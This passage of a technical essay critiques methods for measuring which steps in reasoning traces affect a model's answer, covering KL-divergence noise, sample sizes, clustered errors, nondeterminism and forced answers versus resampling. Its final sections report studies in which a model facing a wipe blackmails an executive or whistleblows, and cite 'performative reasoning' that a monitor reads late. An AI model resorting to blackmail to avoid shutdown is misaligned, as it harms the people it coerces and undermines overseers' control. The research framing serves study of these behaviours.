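The expected value of (p̂ₐ − q̂ₐ)² is pₐ(1 − pₐ)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by pₐ leaves (1 − pₐ), which adds up to K − 1 over K possible answers. The expected estimate under no effect is therefore:

E[KL] ≈ (K − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

With 100 continuations on each side, a useless step has an average KL divergence of 0.01 when there are two possible answers and 0.04 when there are five. In the seats example, a check that raised the share of continuations answering 284 from 90% to 96% had a KL divergence of 0.034, which is lower than the average for a useless step with five possible answers. Even with two possible answers, about one useless step in twenty scores above 0.038.

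Ranking steps by estimated KL divergence therefore places steps higher when the problem's answers are widely scattered. To estimate the range of divergences to expect if a particular step had no effect, the experimenter can pool the continuations from both sides, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recompute the divergence, and repeat this many times.

Rare answers cause more trouble because the formula divides by zero if an answer appears on the first side and never on the second. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016), a theoretical paper, analyses an estimator that prevents this by adding a constant to every count on the second side. The choice of constant can affect the result more than the step does. For example, if there are five possible answers and one appears 5 times in 100 on the first side and never in 100 on the second, that answer alone contributes 0.08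 with a constant of 1 and 0.31 with a constant of 0.01.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A sample-size calculation shows in advance which effects an experiment can detect. For one step in one trace, with p₁ and p₂ as the two probabilities of the answer and δ as the difference between them:

runs per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ. When both rates are near 50%, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so detecting a difference of 5 points takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 runs per arm. With 100 runs per arm, the smallest effect the experiment can reliably detect is about 20 points.

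The same difference is easier to detect when rates are near 0% or 100%, because results vary less there. Detecting the check's effect in the seats example, a change from 90% to 96%, takes about 280 runs per arm. That is still more than most experiments use for one step, so a finding of "no significant effect" often doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter.

Most studies want an average over many problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models, which works equally well for one model with and without an edit:

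problems = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the true effect across problems, σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances between runs on the same problem, and K₁ and K₂ are the runs per problem in each arm. Suppose the true effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across problems, and each σ² is 1/6, the value when solve rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Detecting an average effect of 5 points then takes about 1,080 problems with one run per arm, or about 136 with ten. Extra runs shrink only the σ² terms, so if the effect differs greatly between problems, only more problems will help.

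### Many runs, few problems

An experiment that edits 20 steps in each of ten problems and samples 100 continuations in each of two arms produces 40,000 answers. Treating them as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is, because whatever makes a problem unusually easy or fragile affects all of its answers. If the average effect per problem has a standard deviation of 15 points across problems, the standard error over ten problems is 15/√10, or 4.7 points, however many continuations the experimenter adds.

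*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) represents this dependence with a random intercept, a shift shared by all observations in the same cluster. If the intercept has variance τ² and the remaining noise has variance σ², two observations from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²). With clusters of m observations, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the observations were independent. With 20 steps per problem and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 4.8, so 200 edited steps carry about as much information as 42 independent ones.

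In real evaluations, the correction can be large. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for such correlations. The clustered error was three times as large on a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in many languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If standard errors are half the right size, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 33% of the time.

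A simple remedy is the cluster bootstrap. The experimenter draws whole problems at random with replacement, keeping each problem's steps and continuations together, and computes the average effect. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of these averages gives the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes this method and lists repeated samples of one question as a case that needs it.

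Comparing the two arms on the same problems makes the test more sensitive. The variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so differences in difficulty that both arms share cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise between a model's answers to the same question. In paired comparisons of models, the noise between answers was usually larger, so pairing works best when combined with averaging over several runs. On a coding test of 164 problems, pairing alone reduced the smallest difference that typically counts as significant from 11 points to 8, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

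When each arm is run only once, McNemar's test checks whether the results that changed between arms changed mostly in one direction. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how serving software affects outputs, a change in how the software processed the prompt altered the correctness of 12 out of 500 answers. Nine became right and three became wrong. If both directions are equally likely, a split at least this uneven has a probability of 0.146, so the result is no evidence of a change in accuracy. The test can't show whether 12 changes are more than usual, which the experimenter needs the null flip rate to judge.

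### Searching a trace for the step that matters

Testing every step in a long trace makes false alarms likely. With 20 useless steps and independent tests at the 5% level, at least one step looks significant 64% of the time. *evalci* offers two standard corrections and applies them to every comparison, not just those a researcher might want to report. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the steps it flags, which suits a first search for steps to examine further.

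The corrections address whether a step has an effect, but the estimated size of the effect is also too high if the experimenter picks the step with the largest estimate. When the rates in both arms are near 50%, the difference between two arms of 100 runs each has a standard error of 7 points. The largest of 20 such differences averages about 13 points even if none of the steps has an effect. Choosing the step with one half of the runs and measuring its effect with the other half removes this bias.

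Ye and colleagues define a "reasoning horizon" as the step whose corruption has the largest average effect, and place it at 70–85% of the chain's length. As a check, they also located the point where the effect drops most steeply, which was within one step of the horizon. But both measures come from the same curve, so a chance peak would shift both. Repeating the measurement on new problems would be a better check.

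### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

Even at temperature zero, the same input often gives different outputs. Computers round the numbers they add, and the rounded total depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the trace follows from that choice.

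In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together). For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in a common 16-bit format, the standard deviation of accuracy across these settings was 9 percentage points on a small set of competition problems and about 1 point on MATH500. In one pair of runs, the model assigned probabilities of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have" in the first run, but 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have" in the second. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost vanished.

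An experimenter who uses a company's model over the internet doesn't control these settings. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He on Thinking Machines' blog *Connectionism*, says that outputs vary mainly because the server's load changes, which changes the batch size (as quoted by Willison, 2025). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed controls the sampling but not the arithmetic. The software also has to give the same result whatever other requests are in the batch.

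Results from edited traces can also vary with how the software processes the prefix. When a model writes a trace, the software computes the prefix token by token and stores intermediate results. When an experimenter cuts the trace and resubmits the prefix, the software may reuse those results or recompute them all at once, with slightly different rounding. *Same Request, Different Answer* isolated this effect at temperature zero with one request at a time. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. Switching between reuse and recomputation changed a 7-billion-parameter model's path in 37% of tool-use episodes with 16-bit weights, and in 83% with weights compressed to four bits. Most of these differences may not affect the answer. On school mathematics with four-bit weights, the text differed on 45% of problems, but correctness differed on only 2.4%. Still, an experimenter who compares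 a resubmitted prefix with the original trace can record a changed answer without having edited anything.

Rounding still matters when sampling at a higher temperature. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it can significantly affect sampled text, mainly through tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. But running both arms many times, under the same settings and in mixed order, will spread this variation evenly between them.

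Exact repetition is getting faster. *Detent* (2026) makes outputs independent of the batch at 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of existing software. This reduces the null flip rate at temperature zero to zero, which helps with debugging and replication. A single flip after an edit still doesn't show that the edit's content mattered, because any edit, even an irrelevant one, changes the computation and can change the choice between nearly tied options later in the trace.

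Temperature zero also changes what the experiment measures. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can shift the average score and increase the differences between questions. If a model chooses between two answers in a single token at temperature zero, a step that raises the probability of the right answer from 55% to 90% never changes the model's choice, while a step that raises it from 49% to 51% always does.

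## Forced answers compared with resampled continuations

Extra runs reduce sampling noise, but the experimenter still has to decide what the model does after the cut. The experimenter can force an answer to see what the model can produce if it has to stop there, or resample the continuation to see what result it reaches if it continues. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues applied both methods to the same traces and got opposite rankings of which kinds of sentence matter most.

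### Three scores for one sentence

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. Bogdan and colleagues chose their ten problems of medium difficulty by running the model ten times on each of 1,000 candidates. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace per problem, for a total of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types, including planning, calculation, self-checking and "uncertainty management", which covers doubt and backtracking.

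For the first score, the researchers stopped the trace after each sentence, added "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opening answer box, and sampled 100 answers. If Fᵢ is the distribution of forced answers after sentence i, then:

forced-answer importance = KL(Fᵢ₋₁ ‖ Fᵢ)

The other two scores let the model finish its reasoning. Call the original sentence Sᵢ. The researchers drew 100 continuations from the point just before Sᵢ, so that the model wrote a replacement Tᵢ and went on from there, and another 100 from the point just after Sᵢ. With A as the final answer:

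resampling importance = KL( p(A | Tᵢ) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ) )

counterfactual importance = KL( p(A | Tᵢ, where Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ) )

The sign ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers used a small language model to turn each sentence into a vector, then computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. They counted a replacement as different if the similarity was below 0.8, the median for the replacements in the study.

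The filter can change a score a lot. Suppose a model answers correctly in 90% of continuations after a certain planning sentence, and in 40% when it writes something different. If 80 of 100 replacements only reword the plan, the unfiltered share of correct answers is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If only one wrong answer is possible, the resampling importance is 0.04 and the counterfactual importance is 0.75.

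But the higher score is based on only 20 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates get noisy when few replacements differ, for example fewer than ten, and small samples also push estimated KL divergence upwards. Neighbouring scores also share data, because the 100 continuations that start after one sentence are the same ones that start before the next. One unusual batch therefore distorts two scores.

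### Why the rankings disagree

Forced answers gave calculation sentences the highest scores, but counterfactual importance ranked planning and backtracking sentences above calculation and fact retrieval. The same pattern appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems.

The rankings can disagree because the answer may depend on a step that the model almost always reaches, but only late. Suppose a model decides in sentence 5 to split a problem into cases and works out the last case in sentence 60. Until then, a forced answer is nearly always a wrong guess, so the plan in sentence 5 seems to have no effect. If the model is free to continue, the plan has a large effect on the answer. By sentence 60, however, the model will work out the last case whichever sentence comes next, so resampling sentence 60 changes little. The invented figures below again assume one possible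 wrong answer.

| Sentence | Correct when forced, before and after it | Forced-answer importance | Correct when continued, without and with it | Counterfactual importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (plan) | 5%, 5% | 0 | 40%, 90% | 0.75 |
| 60 (calculation) | 5%, 95% | 2.65 | 95%, 95% | 0 |

Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Forced answers show when the model can first state the answer, while resampling shows when the model becomes likely to reach it. The calculation in sentence 60 scores zero on counterfactual importance because the model would have done it anyway. A verification step can score zero for the same reason if the model would otherwise have run the check a few sentences later.

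In one real trace, the task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates that five digits at four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal instead. It gets 419,430, calculates that this needs 19 bits, flags the conflict with 20, and rechecks its arithmetic before giving the correct answer, 19. In a blog post about the research, Bogdan and Macar report that other sentences in place of sentence 13 usually led to a wrong answer. Forced answers do not reveal the sentence's importance, since their accuracy there is 0, presumably because the only result in the text so far is 20.

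The reversal is less certain for calculations than for plans, because the similarity filter may handle numbers badly. "14 × 23 = 322" and "14 × 23 = 332" differ in one digit, and a general-purpose sentence model will probably rate them as nearly identical. The filter would then discard replacements with a different result, which are the ones most likely to change the answer.

Self-checking sentences came mostly in the second half of the traces and had low counterfactual importance, although they received a lot of attention from later sentences. The labels may explain part of the low score. In the categories GPT-4o used, the example of self-checking ends in "Correct", while "Wait, I made a mistake" counts as uncertainty management. A check that finds an error can therefore be labelled as uncertainty management, which scored high. The researchers also left out every sentence after the point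 where the model gave the same answer in over 98% of continuations, so the averages exclude checks made once the answer was settled.

A check can also change the text that follows it. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much more often a later sentence, or one like it, appears when an earlier sentence is kept. In a trace about printed page numbers, a late "just to be thorough" sentence raised the probability of a further check by 0.43 and that of the final answer statement by 0.41. The trace ended in a wrong answer despite the extra checking.

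### Reasoning that continues after the cue

A forced answer should show what the model can answer at the cut, but the cue to answer may trigger new reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, used two methods to interrupt open models at points between 10% and 90% of the way through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. One method only closed the reasoning block, so the model could still explain itself before answering. The other also opened the required answer format, such as a box for a number, so the model had to answer directly.

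When models were interrupted early, they often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times longer. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. Such an answer is a short continuation, and treating it as a forced answer credits the prefix with reasoning the model did after the cut. Counting the tokens between the cue and the answer would reveal the leakage.

The wording of the cue also affects results. In another condition, Wu and colleagues left the reasoning open and asked the model to answer faster. More than 90% of the new errors came from models that stopped reasoning almost at once. Han and colleagues' cue, which told the model it had enough information, could have influenced their results in a similar way.

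Opening an answer box prevents most leakage, but it makes the model answer in the middle of a thought, which it would rarely do unprompted. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found signs that this distorts the answer. They compared forced answers with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations. In two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the probes predicted the eventual answer much better than forced answers did. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers got worse at predicting the eventual answer in the second half of the trace.

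The decline in the larger versions is hard to explain as a change in the answer the model had settled on, since the trace was getting closer to the final answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced answer may depend too heavily on whatever the model is working on where the trace is cut. For example, if the model is ruling out option B at that point, the cue may produce B.

### Restricting what counts as an answer

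For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues closed the reasoning, opened a structured answer field and read the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. They chose this cue because it most often produced a letter straight away. They used only letters that were among the 20 most probable tokens, and rescaled those letters' probabilities to add up to 100%.

Rescaling can make an undecided model look confident. Suppose the four letters have probabilities of 6%, 2%, 1% and 1%, and the other 90% goes to words such as "unclear". After rescaling, the letters have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the model seems to favour A. A cue that reliably produces letters makes this less likely, but the same cue may fail with another model or after an edit that makes the text unusual. Experimenters can guard against this by reporting the letters' total probability before rescaling.

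Open-ended answers cause a different problem. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of a trace. For numerical questions, they recorded only the most probable next token and used only questions whose correct answer is a single token. If the correct answer is 2 and the model is about to write 24, the first token will be 2 either way with some tokenisers, and the wrong answer counts as correct. In the seats example, a one-digit readout would be the same for 284 and 294.

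Changing the answer format can test whether a result depends on it. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tests whether reasoning models take "some" to mean "some but not all". Longer reasoning made Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B less likely to read it this way. The result held under two ways of stopping the reasoning and in a three-way choice without yes-or-no labels. The three-way choice also changed the question slightly, from what the speaker believes to what follows from the sentence, so the paper uses it only to check for bias towards "yes" or "no".

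The same experiment shows the risk of cutting at a single point. A researcher who stopped the models only at 128 tokens of reasoning would have got the direction of the effect wrong. The "not all" reading was 37.2 percentage points more common at that point than with no reasoning, but 21.8 points less common after 1,024 tokens.

### Unfinished traces and answers already written

An answer can also be missing from the record because the model reached its token limit. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) tested a clinical model adapted from Gemma 4 31B on 217 pairs of maternal and child-health cases. A pair counts as solved only if both diagnoses are right. The model had 3,000 tokens for its first attempt, and in 94 of the 434 cases it returned no usable answer, nearly always because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit.

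| Treatment of the cases | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| No reasoning, direct answer | 53.5% |
| Reasoning, missing answers scored as wrong | 45.2% |
| Reasoning, last diagnosis read from the unfinished text | 59.4% |
| Reasoning, diagnosis requested in a continuation | 63.6% |

Reasoning seems either to lower the score by 8 points or to raise it by 10, depending on how unfinished traces are treated. The same error can distort an editing experiment. If an inserted mistake makes the model reason for longer, more edited traces will hit the token limit. If these are counted as wrong, the loss caused by the limit will be blamed on the mistake. Reporting the share of unfinished traces in each arm would reveal this.

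Adewuyi and colleagues also distinguish asking the model for an answer from reading one it has already written. They wrote rules that search the unfinished text for the last diagnosis the model explicitly chose, marked by phrases such as "let's go with". The rules found such a diagnosis in 75 of the 94 cases. When they closed the reasoning and requested a diagnosis, the model gave the same one in 67 of those 75, so in most cases the request only elicited an answer the model had already written.

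Other answers changed after the request. In one case the model switched from juvenile idiopathic arthritis to osteosarcoma, which was correct. In another it had chosen postpartum haemorrhage due to coagulopathy, a clotting disorder, but then left out the cause, which made a correct answer wrong. An earlier version of the model, before its final stage of training, repeated its written diagnosis in only 58 of 75 cases. A request that changes few of one model's answers may therefore change more of a closely related model's, although the rules were developed on the later version's traces and may suit it better.

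Reading the text can give the wrong answer, because a model may mention an answer without choosing it. The rules also found nothing in 19 of the 94 cases. The last written choice is not always the best place to stop reading. When Adewuyi and colleagues accepted a diagnosis as soon as the model had chosen it twice, the share of solved pairs fell from 59.4% to 56.2%, so some later changes of diagnosis were improvements.

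### Answers copied from the text

A model forced to answer may copy a result stated in the prefix without using the reasoning behind it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this on worked solutions to school mathematics problems that end with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the answer line first, the same kind of corruption reduced accuracy by 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the late steps came from that line.

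Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters mostly followed the wrong line, but Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B about 1% of the time. The measured rate also depended on the rule for extracting answers. In one result for 7-billion-parameter models, it was 30% under strict scoring and 100% after a correction to the scoring. In an editing experiment, a scoring difference that large could easily be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

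Copying could explain part of the ranking in *Thought Anchors*. Calculation sentences often end in a number that could be the answer, and a cue placed right after them makes the model more likely to repeat that number. Planning sentences rarely contain anything to copy.

Models do not always copy the answer stated in a rationale, however. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), a model answered questions when given a written rationale. Removing every sentence that declared an answer caused little or no loss of accuracy. Changing the rationale's answer cues to point to a wrong option reduced accuracy more, but the model chose that option only about 6–8% of the time. Because results differ so much between set-ups, experimenters should remove answer statements in their own data and check whether the effect of an edit remains.

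### When an answer counts as settled

Researchers force a model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and use the record of answers to determine when the model reached its decision. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

The raw records contain many brief flips, in which the answer changes and soon changes back. To remove them, the researchers accepted a new answer only after it had stayed the same for k sentences in a row. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B before and after this smoothing.

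| Task | Answer never changes, raw | Answer never changes, smoothed | Changes per trace, raw | Changes per trace, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Numerical answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Choice of tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Weighted by the number of examples in each task, about 31% of queries show a change in the smoothed records and about 37% in the raw ones. The mix of tasks affects this rate far more than smoothing does. "Decide early" describes numerical problems badly, since the answer changed in about 80% of them and stopping before any reasoning lowered accuracy by about 60 points, compared with 15 on multiple choice. It describes tool choice well, since the model hardly ever changed its choice of tool, but the test used tools that take no arguments, so it covers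 only the easiest decision in a tool call.

Smoothing can also hide a late correction. If k is 3 and a check fixes the answer in the second-to-last sentence, the new answer doesn't last for three sentences, so the smoothed record ends with the wrong answer even though the model went on to give the right one. Brief flips may well be near-ties between two answers, but reporting the probabilities of both is a better way to identify them than smoothing.

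Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with the probe and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial trace and predicted which option the model would choose. They told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference. On MMLU exam questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choices of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved at more similar rates.

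To quantify this, they compared how fast each readout improved over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the difference from the monitor was 0.417 for the probe and 0.505 for forced answers. On GPQA-Diamond it was about 0.01 for both. They call a large gap performative reasoning, in which the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing an answer it is already confident of. But a forced answer that is right from the start can't improve, so easy questions tend to produce a large gap regardless of what the later text contains. Some of the monitor's delay also comes from its instructions to favor "N/A" over an early guess.

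On MMLU, the agreement between probe and forced answers is still good evidence that the answer was available early, because the probe needs no cue. It is weaker evidence that the model had already decided, because a probe might work out the likely answer from information in the activations that the model had not yet used. Boppana and colleagues trained a control probe on random labels, and it predicted answers no better than chance. This result doesn't rule out that possibility, because random labels contain nothing to learn, however much computation a probe can do.

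Their results on backtracking are more consistent with the counterfactual scores than with the idea that such text is empty. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether the words came before or after a shift in the probe.

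*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* adds a truncation test based on the probability that the model's hidden state assigns to the correct answer. Cutting traces at steps where this probability had stabilised before the text stated the answer gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at random steps. The paper takes this as evidence that the answer didn't depend on those steps. But a random cut will often fall before the model has the answer, so it should do worse even if every later step is useful. A fairer comparison would match the cuts on how probable the correct answer already was.

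### What a forced answer can establish

The most obvious reason to use forced answers is that they take much less compute than resampling. Resampling a 144-sentence trace 100 times at each sentence takes 14,400 continuations. If the full trace has 4,200 tokens, the average continuation has about 2,100, for a total of about 30 million tokens. Each forced answer takes only a few tokens, and for multiple-choice questions a single reading of the letter probabilities can replace all 100 samples at each sentence. Boppana and colleagues note that thorough resampling can require a prohibitive amount of compute for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or for very long traces.

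Forcing an answer right after an inserted mistake also shows whether the mistake changed the answer before the model could repair it in later text. The method can get an answer from an agent that has used up its permitted tool calls, too.

A correct forced answer shows that the question, the prefix and the cue are together enough for the model to give that answer. This is all a developer needs to know to decide when to stop a model early. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict when the forced answer had reached its final value. Stopping there saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. A wrong forced answer shows less, because the model may have been likely to reach the right answer if allowed to continue, as it was after sentence 13.

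Two extra measurements make the results easier to interpret. Forcing an answer with no reasoning shows how much the model can do from the question alone. Forcing one after the complete reasoning, just before the model would have answered anyway, shows how often the cue changes the answer. If the forced and natural answers disagree in 10% of traces at that point, a 10% disagreement at an earlier point is not evidence that the missing steps affected the answer.

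Using both methods at the same cut separates cases that either one would confuse. Let A be the answer of interest:

| Forced answers | Continuations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly A | Mostly A | The prefix is enough for A, and later text rarely changes it |
| Mostly another answer | Mostly A | The model still has work to do but is on course for A |
| Mostly A | Often another answer | Later text leads away from A, or the cue favours A |
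| Mostly another answer | Often another answer | The prefix has not yet made A likely |

Suppose the prefix in the seats example contains the mistaken total of 332, and a check follows. If forced answers before the check give 294 and continuations mostly give 284, something later in the text corrects the mistake. Forcing an answer immediately after the check helps to identify the source of the correction. If the answer is now 284, the check supplied it. If the answer is still 294, the check may have done nothing, or it may have started a recalculation that the model has not finished. Only resampling with and without the check can distinguish these two possibilities.

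## Inserted sentences the model would not have written

Many experiments edit a trace by inserting text that the model would have been unlikely to write. In the adding-mistakes test of Lanham and colleagues, for example, a different model wrote the mistakes. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues ask whether such edits lead to wrong conclusions about what written reasoning does. They compare on-policy edits, which insert text the model could plausibly have produced from the prefix, with off-policy edits, which insert text it could not plausibly have produced. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. A language model's policy is the distribution from which it draws its next token.

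Whether text is on-policy depends on how probable it is under the model given the prefix, not on who wrote it. Next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, so the same sentence in the same place has the same effect, rounding aside, whether the model, a researcher or another model wrote it. If sentences from two sources have different effects at the same point, their wording must differ.

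### Four sources of sentences

The main experiments use two fictional office scenarios. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, and it may resort to blackmail. In the other, it may expose private information by whistleblowing. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, with six intended meanings: alternative options, consequences, doubt, ethical considerations, a pause, and questioning the current direction. The sentences came from four sources:

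- The researchers wrote some by hand.
- They took some from other models' traces.
- They took some from the same model's traces in other runs, where the context was different.
- They resampled the rest: the model wrote a batch of candidate sentences at the insertion point, and a filter kept those close to the intended meaning.

The researchers count only the resampled sentences as on-policy. Insertions from the other three sources usually barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The general pattern is better evidence than these extreme cases, which may be partly due to chance.

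Macar and colleagues first inserted sentences at the five positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance. This favored resampled sentences, because the model's own alternatives had already changed the outcome most at those positions. When they repeated the test at random positions as a control, resampled sentences still had larger and more consistent effects, so the choice of positions doesn't explain the result.

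### What the model wrote next

The researchers also examined the 128 characters before and after each insertion. They recorded whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The table gives the three percentages in that order and includes a further test on problems from the MATH dataset.

| Source of sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
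|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 / 10.7 / 64.7 | 14.0 / 7.5 / 78.5 | 9.2 / 26.2 / 64.7 |
| Other models | 26.1 / 9.7 / 64.2 | 25.7 / 3.8 / 70.5 | 24.2 / 25.9 / 49.9 |
| Same model, other runs | 27.6 / 10.3 / 62.0 | 17.8 / 4.5 / 77.8 | 22.5 / 28.9 / 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 / 21.1 / 67.4 | 7.1 / 5.5 / 87.4 | 32.3 / 12.6 / 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no local effect in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. Most of the difference came from resampled sentences being acknowledged more often, since the share of changed plans was nearly the same. In the whistleblowing scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan more often than handwritten ones.

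These percentages also need a null rate, which could be measured by applying the same rubric to unedited passages and counting how often it finds an effect. A model weighing up which emails to send often changes direction within a sentence or two without any insertion, and such a change would count under the rubric as an effect of the inserted sentence. The labels are sometimes generous too. After one inserted question about whether something was "within the realm of possible actions", the model wrote that the system needed to respond before 5 PM, and this was labelled an acknowledgement.

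In mathematics the order reverses, with 9.2% of handwritten sentences having no local effect, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than changes of strategy do. A sentence like "Wait, let me think about this more carefully" fits almost anywhere in a solution. Reasoning models often write such sentences themselves in mathematics, so some of the handwritten insertions may have been on-policy by the researchers' own definition. Measuring how probable each inserted sentence was given its prefix would test this. Without that measurement, the on-policy explanation is consistent with either result.

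The researchers also scored the size of each local effect from 0 to 5, and resampled sentences still came first in mathematics, with a mean of 3.84 against 3.49 for handwritten ones. This doesn't undo the reversal. If the 32.3% of resampled sentences with no effect had scored zero, the mean could not have exceeded 0.677 × 5, or about 3.4. Insertions classed as ignored under the rubric must therefore have received substantial scores. The score is based on comparing the meaning of the text before and after the insertion, so it may reflect any change of subject.

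The standard error for resampled sentences is 0.06, compared with 0.02 for each of the other sources. If the scores vary about equally, there were roughly one-ninth as many resampled cases as cases from each other source, possibly because the model often offered no candidate with the intended meaning. In that case, the researchers could test resampled doubt only where the model was already inclined to doubt, and the comparison mixes the effect of a sentence's source with the effect of its position. Comparing all four sources only at positions where resampling succeeded would separate the two effects.

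The evidence that on-policy edits have larger effects is therefore fairly good for the two office scenarios but does not extend to mathematics. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Macar and colleagues likewise limit the claim to decision-making tasks.

### Whether the sentences match in meaning

A fair comparison of sources needs sentences that differ in plausibility but not in meaning. The published examples suggest that their meanings were only loosely matched. One resampled sentence in the "consequences" group is "Is there an action required for that?", which the model wrote after looking at a news email. That sentence is about whether the email needs a reply, while its handwritten counterpart is about the potential consequences of an action.

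In the "pause" group, the resampled example appears to be "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess." That is a plan to put to colleagues, while the handwritten sentence only tells the model to think more carefully. Asking for a delay is an alternative to blackmail, so the resampled sentence could lower the blackmail rate whoever wrote it. "But I'm not sure." appears among both the examples from other models and those from the same model. The labels record only where a sentence came from, and the model could easily have written that one at many points in a trace.

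Some of the advantage of resampled sentences may come from their content, because the model wrote them with the details of the situation in its context. An experimenter could test this by having another model reword each resampled sentence while keeping its details. If the reworded sentences work just as well, the content was responsible for the advantage.

The researchers matched meanings by the cosine similarity of sentence vectors, the measure that *Thought Anchors* also used. Sentences that score as similar can still affect the answer differently. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two self-checking steps in a trace on a geometry problem. The first flags a possible error in the problem setup, and the second flags one in the coordinates of a point. In repeated continuations, the first step left the probability of the eventual answer unchanged,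 while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. The steps come at different points in the trace, which may account for part of the difference, but a filter based only on similarity could treat them as interchangeable.

Asking a language model to judge the match may not solve this. Du and colleagues had models read whole traces and rate how much each step changed the probability of the final answer. The labels came from a limited number of continuations, so even a perfect judge could not have scored 100%. On the main test problems, the best judge without special training scored one-ninth of the estimated maximum. Training helped considerably with traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right one.

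### Why unlikely text might have less effect

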